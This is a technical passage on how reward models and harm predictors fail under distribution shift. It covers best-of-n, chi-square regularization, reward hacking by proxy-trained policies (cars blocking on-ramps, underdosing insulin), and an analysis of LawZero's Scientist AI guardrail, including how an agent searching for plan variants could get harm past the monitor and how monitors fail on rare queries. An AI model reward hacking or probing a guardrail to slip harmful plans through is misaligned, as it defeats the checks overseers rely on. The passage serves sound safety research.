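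The chi-square bound limits how far the scores of selected answers are from their true rewards. For n = 64, the average absolute error is at most √(32.3·ε), which is 0.057 when ε is 0.0001. For large n, this bound grows roughly as √(nε/2). *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them* (2025) proves that results on some problems do worsen at this rate. The proof constructs cases where best-of-n falls short of a better policy by more than 0.95·√(nε/32), or about 0.013 for the same n and ε. It uses an answer with a base probability of at least 3/n, so n draws include it more than 95% of the time, and including it lowers the true reward that best-of-n obtains. For large n, the upper bound on the error is about four times this lower bound on the shortfall.

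### Whether the base model covers good answers

A developer may need a larger n to find good answers at all. If good answers have a base probability of one in a thousand, 64 draws include one only 6% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 draws to reach 95%. But 3,000 draws can also make other rare answers up to 3,000 times as common, including those the reward model overrates.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) studies what determines "coverage", by which it means the probability that a pre-trained model gives to high-quality responses. Good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-n to succeed. Developers usually judge pre-training by cross-entropy (average log loss), but the paper finds that this can be a poor predictor of later performance.

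Two made-up models show how this can happen. Both are compared with an ideal model that writes only good answers. Model A gives every good answer 1/e, or about 37%, of the probability the ideal model gives it. Model B matches the ideal model on 90% of prompts, but on the other 10% it gives each good answer only e⁻¹⁰ of that probability, or about one part in 22,000. Both models have an average excess log loss of 1 nat. With 64 draws per prompt, model A almost always produces at least one good answer, while model B almost always produces none on that 10% of prompts.

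The excess log loss in this example is the KL divergence from the ideal answers to the model's answers, which is the average log density ratio. Best-of-n depends instead on how often that ratio is too large for n draws to make up for. This is the same kind of quantity as λ(w > γ) in the bound that assumes the worst for queries whose density ratio w exceeds a threshold γ.

*The Coverage Principle* shows that maximum-likelihood training, which includes next-token prediction, implicitly improves coverage. It also shows that coverage generalizes faster than cross-entropy does, without a spurious dependence on quantities such as text length. A model's cross-entropy can therefore make sampling look less likely to work than it is. The paper also proves benefits for some ways of improving coverage directly, such as choosing between training checkpoints, normalizing gradients, and changing how the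 model generates its answers.

### When low error leads to a bad policy

A language model's policy gives a probability distribution over answers for each prompt. Best-of-n and quantilizers can move the policy only a limited distance from the base model. A learner that searches all policies for the highest score has no such limit, so even an accurate reward model may lead it to a very bad policy.

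Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that a bad policy gives only answers from a set A. Suppose also that a reward model gives every answer in A a score of 1 and scores all other answers correctly. Its average absolute error under the base model π is at most π(A). If one in a million base answers falls in A, the error is at most one in a million, yet the bad policy gets the highest possible score. Testing the reward model on fresh answers from the base model would almost never reveal the problem.

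*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves results of this kind for reinforcement learning, where actions also affect later situations. For any fixed average error above zero, some training distributions allow a reward model with that error to produce a policy with high regret, meaning that its true reward is far below the best achievable. These distributions rarely cover what some high-regret policy does. The paper also shows that similar failures remain possible when training penalizes departures from a reference policy.

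They also prove a positive result with the order of the choices reversed. If the training distribution is fixed first and covers everything, a low enough error guarantees low regret. The largest-ratio bound gives a simple version of this. If the rarest answer has base probability p, no policy has a density ratio above 1/p. A reward model with an average absolute error of k can then overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best policy by at most k/p each, so regret is at most 2k/p. If p is one in a billion, guaranteeing regret below 0.1 with this bound requires an average error below 0.00000000005.

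The negative result concerns which reward models are possible and doesn't establish which ones training produces. A real reward model might generalize well to answers in A, and would then give the bad policy a low score, but a low average error under π is not evidence that it generalizes well there.

### Penalizing the chi-square divergence

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy to maximize its average score minus β times its KL divergence from the base model. The optimal policy has a density ratio proportional to exp(score/β), which can be enormous for a slightly overrated answer when β is small. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, instead penalize the chi-square divergence. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the KL penalty allows ratios of up to about exp(R/β), while the chi-square penalty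 allows only about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are about 485 million and 21.

The chi-square penalty works because it matches the bound on the reward model's error. Write C for the policy's 1 + χ², and ε for the average squared error on base answers (here, the error in the difference between two answers' rewards). By the chi-square bound, the average error on the policy's own answers is at most about √(Cε). The penalty subtracts βC. Whatever the value of C,

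√(Cε) − βC ≤ ε/(4β).

The left side is the possible overestimate minus the penalty. It is largest at √C = √ε/(2β) and shrinks beyond that, because βC grows faster than √(Cε). A policy that moves far from the base model may exploit larger errors, but the penalty is greater than what it can gain from them. A KL penalty doesn't guarantee this, since C can be huge even when KL is small.

This leads to a guarantee against any comparison policy. If C\* is that policy's own 1 + χ², the trained policy's true reward falls short of it by at most a constant times

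√(C\*·ε) + β·C\* + ε/β.

With ε = 0.0001, C\* = 4 and β = 0.005, each of the three terms is 0.02. With the best β, the whole expression is proportional to √(C\*·ε). Since ε is inversely proportional to the number of human comparisons, matching a policy with twice the C\* takes about twice as many comparisons.

Huang and colleagues turn this into a training method called χPO, which modifies direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a policy on human comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It treats β·ln w as an answer's reward, up to a constant for each prompt, while χPO uses β·(w + ln w). The added w produces the chi-square penalty. The logarithm keeps every answer's probability above zero, which the method needs to recover rewards from the policy.

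Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single prompt and n human comparisons. Half the time, the base model gives a safe answer worth 0.5, and almost all its other answers are worthless. Two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have probability 1/(2n). With probability about 14%, neither rare answer appears in any comparison, and the reward model may then swap their values. If it does, with n = 10,000 and β = 0.01, a KL-penalized policy almost always gives the rare worthless answer, while the chi-square penalty limits that answer to about 1% of responses. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 would also work here, but Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate example where no β works for the KL penalty.

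The guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. It also assumes that the class of policies contains the best penalized policy and that the rewards implied by the policies are bounded. The constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Choosing the best β requires C\*, which developers generally don't know.

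If people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no method can give an equivalent guarantee. Huang and colleagues construct two such problems where the best policy has a density ratio of at most 2. The learner is given two preference models, one of which is correct, but no amount of data from the base model guarantees an error below 1/8 in both problems.

They tested χPO on summarizing online posts, using a language model with about a billion parameters. GPT-4o judged how often each trained model's summaries beat a baseline. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

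| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At their best settings the methods are about equal, since the difference of 0.7 points is smaller than the standard error of either result. The same β imposes different amounts of restraint in the two methods, so the rows don't compare them on equal terms. The experiment mainly shows that χPO is much less sensitive to a poor choice of β or too much training. Huang and colleagues call these evaluations preliminary.

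*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the same idea, known as pessimism, to best-of-n. Its method is modeled on random network distillation, in which one network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar inputs. The copy tends to be poor on unfamiliar inputs, so the mismatch between the two networks' outputs can indicate that an answer's score is unreliable. The paper proves that pessimistic selection beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified setting, with linear and two-layer networks and idealized training. According to the paper, this setting isn't meant to be a realistic model of language or rewards.

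### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

A reward written by hand can also mislead. A traffic planner might reward self-driving cars for raising the average speed, because on ordinary roads higher speeds go with shorter journeys. In a simulation from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), cars trained on this reward learned to block the on-ramps. Highway traffic then moved freely, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

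Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward under some base policy, here ordinary driving. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. In such environments, a query is a state together with an action. The distribution λ is the new policy's occupancy measure, which describes how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, and π is the base policy's occupancy measure.

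Their guarantee has a short proof. Rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under π. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²)·Z, where Z has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the average of Z under λ is at most √χ². Rearranging gives

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²) ],

where each gain is measured in standard deviations under the base policy.

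Guaranteeing a true gain from best-of-n requires a higher correlation ρ between the proxy and the true reward when n is larger. If proxy scores are Gaussian, best-of-4 raises the proxy by 1.03 standard deviations with a χ² of 1.29, and the guaranteed true gain is positive if ρ exceeds 0.42. Best-of-64 raises the proxy by about 2.3 standard deviations, but χ² is 31.3, so ρ must exceed about 0.91. With ρ = 0.95, best-of-64 guarantees a true gain of about 0.6 standard deviations. If the two rewards were jointly Gaussian, the true gain would be about 2.2, because the correlation would also hold among the highest scores.

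A developer can try to maximize the right-hand side during training. But she has to estimate ρ, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that an improvement in true reward is hard to guarantee in general. If the right-hand side stays at or below zero, the result doesn't show that the new policy is better than the base policy.

The theorem requires a penalty on the occupancy measure. Ordinary RLHF instead penalizes differences between the two policies' actions in each state. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but not when small changes accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step saved money but pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the penalties that compare only actions can provide a general lower bound on the gain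 in true reward.

They trained policies in five environments. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs, using the penalty strength that worked best for each method.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
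| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Every policy trained without a penalty did worse than the base policy. In glucose control, most of the improvement came from penalizing occupancy, since a KL occupancy penalty reached −48.9, almost as good as χ². The evidence that χ² beats KL is weaker. For chatbot answers, the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the spread of 0.27 between runs of the KL method, and the "true" reward was itself a larger reward model. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on the states visited gave the best result, −10.24.

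A developer without access to the true reward couldn't choose the best penalty strength as this comparison did. For such a developer, it helps that χ² and occupancy penalties also tended to work over a wider range of strengths.

### Learning from recorded decisions

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on records of past decisions, without trying new ones. Its theory measures coverage by a concentrability coefficient, which compares the states and actions a policy would reach with those in the records. One version is the largest density ratio, and another is the ratio's average under the new policy, which equals 1 + χ². Some guarantees, such as the chi-square guarantee above, require this coefficient to be small only for the policy the learner is meant to match. Others, including those for DPO, require it to be small for every policy the learner might choose.

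Even good coverage of every policy may not be enough to learn from a reasonable amount of data. Many methods learn a value function, which predicts the total future reward from each state and action. In *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Jiang (2019) showed that a reasonable amount of data is enough if the concentrability coefficient is bounded and the class of functions is closed under the method's update step, so that updating any function in the class gives another one in it. They conjectured that the second assumption could not be replaced with realizability, which requires only that the class contain the true value function.

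Foster and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*. They showed that even with realizability and bounded concentrability, on some problems any algorithm needs an amount of data that grows as a power of the number of states. For problems with very many states, such as those involving images or text, this could be far more data than anyone has.

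The lower bound is consistent with the density-ratio bounds. If a learner had a value function with a small average squared error on the recorded decisions, bounded concentrability would keep the error small under every policy, and the learner could use the function to find a good policy. The lower bound therefore implies that the learner cannot reliably obtain such a function from a modest amount of data. In ordinary regression, each example has a label whose average is the target. A recorded decision includes the immediate reward and the next state, but not the value of that state, so the learner often has to use its own estimate, which may be wrong.

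## The harm predictor in the Scientist AI proposal

A harm predictor blocks answers that look dangerous, whereas a reward model picks the answers that a system gives. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the 2026 source of the letters π and λ, proposes a harm predictor. The paper sets one condition on the training queries and another on the deployment queries, and a density ratio connects the two conditions.

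A team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the paper at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in June 2025. Earlier that year, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, warned about AI systems that plan and pursue goals on their own and offered "Scientist AI" as a possible safer path. Canada and Germany are backing LawZero with C$300 million, which will pay for researchers and computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero is still developing the system, so the argument below is about a design, and there are no measured error rates to check it against.

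### From the posterior to the guardrail

The predictor takes a query, which consists of a condition and a statement, and returns the probability that the statement is true if the condition holds. The training loss is zero only if the predictor matches the target, the Bayesian posterior, on every query.

Two features of the training are meant to keep the predictor from picking up goals. First, before training, software labels each record as a fact or a claim that somebody made. A flat-earth website then counts as evidence of what its writers said, not of the shape of the Earth. Second, the training never rewards the predictor for what happens in the world after it gives an answer. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls this property consequence invariance.

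Separate software, called the scaffold, decides what to release. The guardrail works as follows:

1. The developers describe a harmful event H in words.
2. The scaffold proposes to release some answer q.
3. It asks the predictor for the probability of H if q is released, and for the probability of H if nothing is released.
4. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and subtracts the second from the first.
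5. If the increase is at least a threshold α, it withholds the answer.

For example, an answer that raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by 0.70. With α = 0.5, the scaffold would withhold that answer. The same check can apply to another AI system's proposed action.

The guardrail depends on the accuracy of these two probabilities. If the predictor underestimates the harm from releasing an answer, or overestimates the harm that would happen anyway, the estimated increase is too small and a dangerous answer gets through.

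### What the training average covers

Under Requirement 5.17, the training loss is an average over queries drawn from π, and safety queries have a total probability of at least τ under π. The safety queries are the guardrail's harm questions, including every query whose released answer could change the probability of H. The paper writes the minimum as τₛ and doesn't give it a value.

Call the set of safety queries S. Since no query has a negative excess loss, the part of the average that comes from S cannot exceed the whole:

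π(S) · (average of ℓ over S) ≤ ε, so the average of ℓ over S is at most ε/τ.

This is the largest-ratio bound for a shift that drops all queries outside S and keeps the relative frequencies of queries within S the same. The largest ratio is then 1/π(S), which is at most 1/τ.

Deployment will probably change the mix of queries within S as well. If some queries are up to r times as common among deployed safety queries as among training safety queries, the bound becomes r·ε/τ. The requirement doesn't limit r, because it concerns only the total probability of S. Developers could meet it with a training set in which nearly all the safety queries are about chemistry, then deploy the guardrail mainly against cyberattacks.

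Both factors apply to the three-class assistant from earlier sections. Its hazard-related queries make up 0.1% of training, so if they are the safety queries, ε/τ is 1,000ε. Chemistry queries make up half of the hazard-related queries in training and 95% in deployment, so r is 1.9. The average loss on hazard-related queries in deployment is therefore at most 1,900ε.

### Convergence in deployment

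Assumption 4.13 is that the predictor converges to the posterior "in λ-probability" as training continues. This means that there is an error tolerance that shrinks to zero, and the share of deployment queries on which the predictor differs from the posterior by more than this tolerance also shrinks to zero.

Bengio's team uses this assumption to prove that confident mistakes become rare. For a small number ρ, a confident mistake is a query on which the predictor's answer is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1, but the posterior is more than ρ away from that endpoint. With ρ = 0.1, an answer below 5% is a confident mistake if the posterior is above 10%. In any confident mistake, the answer and the posterior differ by more than ρ/2, and by assumption such differences become rare.

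The guarantee is distributional, as stated in Remark 4.15. After any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on some queries, as long as they are rare in deployment. Even then, if the guardrail answers a billion queries and is badly wrong on one in a million, it makes a thousand serious errors.

The paper assumes the convergence under λ and does not derive it from the average loss under π. For a fixed λ that π covers, though, a derivation exists. Suppose the loss is excess log loss, and let A be the set of queries on which the predictor misses the posterior by more than δ. By Pinsker's inequality, the loss on each of them is at least 2δ², so π(A) is at most ε/(2δ²). The earlier truncation bound, with a threshold of γ on the density ratio, then gives

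λ(A) ≤ γ·π(A) + λ(w > γ) ≤ γ·ε/(2δ²) + λ(w > γ).

A large enough γ makes the last term as small as desired, because w is finite on every query that can occur. With γ fixed, the other term goes to zero as ε does. This works for every δ, so δ can also shrink, as long as it shrinks slowly enough.

The proof gives no rate, because λ(w > γ) can fall arbitrarily slowly as γ grows. Suppose a tenth of deployment queries have density ratios above a billion. Their total probability in training is then below one in ten billion, so the predictor could lose a nat on each of them and add less than one ten-billionth to ε. Convergence would still hold in the limit, but nobody could measure a training run's average loss that precisely.

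Convergence can fail if λ changes during training. For example, suppose the t-th query in an infinite list has training probability 2⁻ᵗ. If the predictor at step t is wrong only on the t-th query, and users ask only that query, then the average loss over the training distribution goes to zero while every deployed query gets a wrong answer.

That example requires infinitely many queries. The paper limits query length, so a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many. If each has a nonzero probability in training, a small enough ε rules out large errors on all of them. This helps little in practice, because ε may have to be extremely small. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens. If all were equally likely in training, an error of one nat on one string would add only about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ to the average.

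λ can be expected to change with the predictor, although the assumption treats it as fixed once the dataset is fixed. A guardrail query contains the answer q that the scaffold would release, and q comes from the predictor, so changing the predictor changes the queries.

### What a small loss permits

Suppose the average excess log loss ε is 0.0001 nats and safety queries make up 1% of training, so τ = 0.01. The average excess log loss on safety queries is then at most 0.01 nats. These numbers are made up, and the calculations in this subsection do not come from the paper.

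If releasing an answer would raise the posterior probability of harm from 1% to 50%, the log-odds should rise by 4.6. For simplicity, this example treats the 1% as already known, so each decision needs only one query. If the predictor also gives 1% for the case of release, the calculated increase is zero, and the scaffold releases the answer.

This mistake costs

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) = 1.61 nats.

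With an average of 0.01 nats, the guardrail can therefore fail on at most 0.01/1.61 = 0.62% of the safety queries in training. If those queries were about 161 times as common in deployment, they would make up all the deployed safety queries, and the guardrail would fail every time. If they were 16 times as common, it would fail on about a tenth of the deployed safety queries.

Other mistakes are much cheaper:

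| Posterior probability of harm | Predictor's answer | Error in log-odds | Excess log loss (nats) | Largest share of training safety queries | Ratio at which every deployed safety query could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 4.6 | 1.61 | 0.62% | 161 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.75 | 0.021 | 48% | 2.1 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 4.6 | 0.036 | 28% | 3.6 |

At ρ = 0.1, the middle row is the confident mistake that adds the least to the log loss. The last row is more worrying because its log-odds error is as large as the first row's, and so distorts the guardrail's decision just as badly, but adds only about a forty-fifth as much to the loss. Log loss averages over possible outcomes, and when the posterior probability of harm is 1%, a predictor that all but rules out harm is nearly right 99% of the time. The guardrail compares log-odds, where the difference between 1% and 0.01% is large. Designers who worry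 about unlikely disasters would need a much smaller ε than the first row suggests, or a training loss that penalizes such errors more heavily.

The table shows the worst case that the average loss allows. To reach it, a predictor would have to match the posterior exactly on every other query, and all of its loss would have to come from false reassurance. A real predictor would make errors on more queries, and many of them would be false alarms. Testing would also help. For the first row, 10,000 fresh safety queries from the training distribution would include about 62 failures. A tester can't compute the exact posterior, but could notice that harms predicted to have a 1% chance kept happening, at least for harms that are safe to observe.

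The ratio of 161 is plausible if something is searching for answers that pass the guardrail. An agent that submits variants of a harmful plan until the guardrail accepts one selects for plans whose harm the predictor underestimates, much as best-of-n selects for overrated answers. The paper's safety argument does not cover adversarial queries.

### The argument from coordination

Bengio's team has a reply that doesn't depend on λ. They are mainly concerned with harms that no single mistake is likely to cause, such as an AI system slowly escaping human oversight. To let such a harm through, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger repeatedly, in ways that fit together. The team argues that predictors with this pattern of errors are extremely rare, and that nothing in training favours them.

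The formal version starts from the distribution of predictors at initialization and sorts them into narrow bands of training loss. A predictor is dangerous if, under the posterior, its guarded deployment would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe compared with a scaffold that withholds everything.

Let R_shell be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band at initialization. Requirement 5.23 says that training raises the fraction in any band by at most a factor C_bad. Theorem 5.26 then says that at every step of training

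probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad · R_shell.

In each band, the fraction of dangerous predictors is at most C_bad · R_shell. The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is an average of these fractions, weighted by how likely training is to be in each band, so it is also at most C_bad · R_shell.

The result depends almost entirely on the size of the two factors. The paper supports a small R_shell with the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to miss 100 dangerous turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same research programme, Bengio likewise argues that agentic predictors make up an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

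The paper says that the chatbot figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This caution is justified because mistakes often have a common cause. A predictor that has wrongly learned that a certain kind of flattery is harmless will miss it in every conversation. If one predictor in a million has this misconception, and it is enough to cause all 10,000 mistakes, the dangerous fraction is at least one in a million, even without any plan or hidden goal. The paper counts a systematic misreading that leads to H as dangerous and says that it must be rare within a band, but this rarity is a premise of the argument and isn't established by multiplying small probabilities.

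### Rare queries within a loss band

An appendix gives a geometric reason to expect a small R_shell. In its simplest case, all the predictors in a band are equally far from the posterior, and the direction of the deviation is random among d dimensions. Danger requires at least a share v of the squared deviation to fall in m particular dimensions, where the typical share is only m/d. The probability of this is at most

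exp( −(d/2) · D(m/d ‖ v) ),

where D(a ‖ b) is the KL divergence between coin flips with probabilities a and b. (The paper has the two arguments of D the other way round, which can make the bound too small. For m = 2, d = 200 and v = 0.1, the exact probability is 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.00003, and the paper's formula gives 0.0000005. The corrected bound is still exponential.)

With a million dimensions, 100 of them critical, and a required share of 1%, the bound is about 10⁻²⁰⁶⁰. The team expects the logarithm of C_bad to grow at most in proportion to the number of critical errors. Even if each of the 100 added one nat to that logarithm, C_bad would be only about 10⁴³, and the product would still be negligible.

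This calculation treats all dimensions alike, but the training loss weights each query by π. Under squared loss, if a predictor could set each answer separately, a random predictor in a narrow band would have a typical squared error on query x proportional to 1/π(x). Errors on rare queries are larger because the loss gives them less weight. Suppose the 100 critical queries are each a hundredth as common in training as the rest. Their typical share of the squared deviation then rises from 0.01% to about 1%, the level needed for danger. Nearly half of the predictors in the band would reach that level, so the bound would be useless.

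The paper warns of this possibility in general terms, saying that the exponent can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions where the loss is flat. Requirement 5.17 helps by giving safety queries a minimum weight as a group, but the critical ones can still be rare within that group. The argument about predictors therefore partly depends on π and doesn't fully avoid the problem of shifted queries.

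Dangerous predictors can be rare even when the bound is useless. To be dangerous, a predictor's large errors on the 100 critical queries would also have to be underestimates. If the signs of the errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that all 100 were underestimates would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. Whether this estimate applies again depends on how independent a trained network's errors are.

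### C_bad as a ratio bound

C_bad limits how much more common a rare, bad set of predictors can become, just as the largest density ratio does for a rare, bad set of queries.

| | Queries | Predictors in a loss band |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | training distribution π | distribution at initialization |
| After the shift | deployment distribution λ | distribution after training |
| Bad set | queries with large errors | dangerous predictors |
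| Limit on the increase | W | C_bad |

The paper has an advantage in that C_bad has to cover only the dangerous set, while W must cover every possible set of queries because nobody knows where the errors are. Within a band, the increase equals the average density ratio over the dangerous set, so training can make other predictors far more common without raising C_bad. The bands also help, because training makes accurate predictors far more common than they were at initialization, and comparing only predictors with similar losses removes most of that change.

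Requirement 5.23 is only that C_bad be finite, which guarantees very little by itself. If R_shell were 10⁻³⁰, C_bad would have to be below 10²⁴ to keep the probability of a dangerous predictor under one in a million. According to the paper, neither number can be computed directly in practice. The paper suggests training many predictors, grouping them by loss and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but a search that found none would not confirm it, because random initialization would practically never produce a predictor with a loss as low as a trained one's.

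The argument for a small C_bad is that training contains no signal about the consequences of deployment, which removes an obvious way for training to favour dangerous predictors. The paper acknowledges that danger could still be linked by accident to something that training does favour, such as simplicity. It proposes testing whether features such as gradients can identify dangerous predictors among those with equal losses.

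### Honest mistakes and the limiting case

The theorem still holds for harms that one wrong answer can cause, but it is of little use there, because a predictor can be dangerous without any coordination and R_shell may therefore be large. LawZero says that the argument does not by itself cover "one-off honest mistakes", and describes it as a formal case resting on assumptions. For a harm such as releasing a working recipe for a weapon, safety therefore still depends on how often the guardrail is wrong on the queries it receives, which depends on ε, τ and the density ratio.

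The density ratio also matters for readers who doubt Requirement 5.23. For them, the paper shows, without any assumption about C_bad, that the guarded system becomes as safe as one that uses the exact posterior if training goes on long enough. This simpler result still requires the predictor to be accurate on deployment queries, which Assumption 4.13 provides, and it gives no guarantee for any particular amount of training.

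Both results also assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe enough. Checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this. If a thousand released answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01, and the increases added up, a one-in-a-million chance of harm would become about 2%.

### Criticism and additions

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong that criticizes the earlier proposal and not the theorem, argues that a system cannot learn what causes what from passive data unless it makes causal assumptions or takes actions. One commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects. The dispute matters here because the guardrail has to predict what would happen if the scaffold released an answer, which is a causal question. If the data leave the causes uncertain, the posterior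 should be uncertain too, and a cautious threshold could allow for that. If the prior favours the wrong causes, a predictor could have an excess loss of zero and still misjudge the harm.

The post also objects that a system asked how to cure cancer might describe a plan that involves building an AI agent. A guardrail might catch such a plan, but only if it predicts the harm correctly on a kind of query that may be very rare in training.

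*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests replacing the single harm estimate with a range of probabilities. The scaffold would compare the top of the range with its threshold, and could then deploy the answer, abstain or defer the decision. In the first row of the table above, with α = 0.5, a range of 1% to 60% would prevent the failure, but a range of 0.5% to 1.5% would not. The method therefore works only if the ranges widen on queries where the predictor is wrong, and a small average loss doesn't guarantee that either.

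*AI Safety* (2026) proposes to supplement the predictor with other controls that are partly independent of it. In the worked example, if a second monitor misses 1% of dangerous answers independently of the predictor, both fail together on 0.0062% of the safety queries in training. The density ratio at which every deployed safety query could fail then rises from about 161 to about 16,100. But if the developers trained both on similar data, the two are likely to be weak on the same rare queries, and the second monitor would add much less protection.

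## Refusing unfamiliar queries and widening the training data

A developer can lower the largest density ratio in two ways. One is to refuse the queries where the ratio is high, perhaps by passing them to a person. The other is to add such queries to the training data. (The guardrail in the previous section also withholds answers, but because of their predicted harm, not because the query is unfamiliar.)

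### Refusing queries above a cap

Suppose the system refuses every query whose density ratio exceeds a cap c and answers the rest. If a refusal counts as zero loss, the average loss in deployment is

Σ π(x)·w(x)·ℓ(x), summed over queries with w(x) ≤ c, which is at most c·ε.

Refusing queries whose density ratio w exceeds c gives a refusal rate of λ(w > c). In the three-class example with ε = 0.001 and c = 10, the system refuses all hazard-related queries, which are 20% of deployment, and the bound on the average loss falls from 0.2 to 0.01. The largest ratio among the remaining queries is 3.03, so a bound of about 0.003 also holds. Both bounds count refused queries as zero loss. Over answered queries alone, they are a quarter higher.

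Refusals usually cost something too, because the user goes without help or a person has to step in. If each refusal costs k, the total is at most

c·ε + k·λ(w > c).

This is the earlier truncation bound with k in place of the maximum loss L. If k = 0.05 and c is the largest remaining ratio, the total is at most 0.013, compared with 0.2 for a system that answers everything.

### Conservative classifiers

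The post *Conservative classifiers* applies the reasoning behind quantilizers to refusal. Its example is a system that learns from people's moral judgments about ordinary problems and then has to judge whether to fill the universe with tiny smiley faces. The post derives its rule as follows, with c for the post's d and a training average of ε instead of 1:

1. The system knows π and predicts the distribution λ of the next query. It knows that using the classifier costs at most ε on average under π, but not which queries are costly.
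2. It answers each query x with some probability a(x). The expected cost of its answers must be at most c·ε, wherever the costs fall.
3. In the worst case, the whole cost falls on one query x. The expected cost is then w(x)·a(x)·ε, so w(x)·a(x) can be at most c for every x.
4. Each query has its own limit, so the system answers as often as possible by setting a(x) = min(1, c/w(x)).
5. It chooses the c that minimizes the worst-case total, c·ε + k·E_π[(w − c)₊].

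That total is the earlier threshold bound, again with k in place of L. In the example with ε = 0.001 and k = 0.05, the best c is 3.03. The system then answers all everyday and technical queries and 1.5% of hazard-related ones, with a worst-case total of 0.0129. Refusing all hazard-related queries would give a worst-case total of 0.0130.

The post calls it "somewhat worrying" that the system answers every query with some probability. If each attempt gets a fresh random decision, a user who keeps resubmitting a hazard-related query has a 50% chance of getting an answer within about 46 attempts. A strict cutoff prevents this and has almost no added downside here.

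For a series of queries, the post replaces w(x) with the expected number of times x appears in the series, divided by π(x). This can give a much tighter bound. Suppose training covers 100 equally likely queries, and users then ask each of them once in a known order. Each query has a ratio of 100 when it comes up, so adding up the single-query guarantees bounds the total error by 10,000ε. The guarantee for the whole series bounds it by 100ε.

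The most serious difficulty the post lists is that the system must predict λ accurately. If it expects hazard-related queries to make up 0.2% of deployment when the true share is 20%, it estimates their ratio as 2 and answers them all. The post suggests a rule that minimizes the worst-case cost over several predictions, only one of which has to be right.

Timestamps cause the opposite failure. Every new query has a later timestamp than any training query, so the system would refuse almost everything. Ignoring timestamps solves this if they don't affect the predictor's error, but somebody has to judge whether they do.

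The analysis also assumes that the losses from separate answers add up and that the system's decisions don't affect later queries. The second assumption fails when a user rewords a refused question. The rule uses only the average loss under π, although the classifier may also be known to do well on other distributions.

### Abstaining with a sample of new queries

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) use a sample from λ instead of a prediction of it. They study yes-or-no questions and assume that some classifier in a known class answers all of them correctly. The learner gets n labelled queries from π and n unlabelled ones from λ, and returns a classifier and a set of queries on which to use it.

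No method can promise a low refusal rate under λ, because deployment might consist entirely of unfamiliar queries. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore limit the rate of wrong answers under λ and the rate of refusals under π. Limiting only one of these rates is easy. As *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) points out, refusing every query produces no errors, and answering "no" to every query produces no refusals. A low refusal rate under π also limits how often queries with w ≤ c are refused in deployment. By the same reasoning as the largest-ratio bound, these refusals make up a fraction of deployment queries that is at most c times the refusal rate under π.

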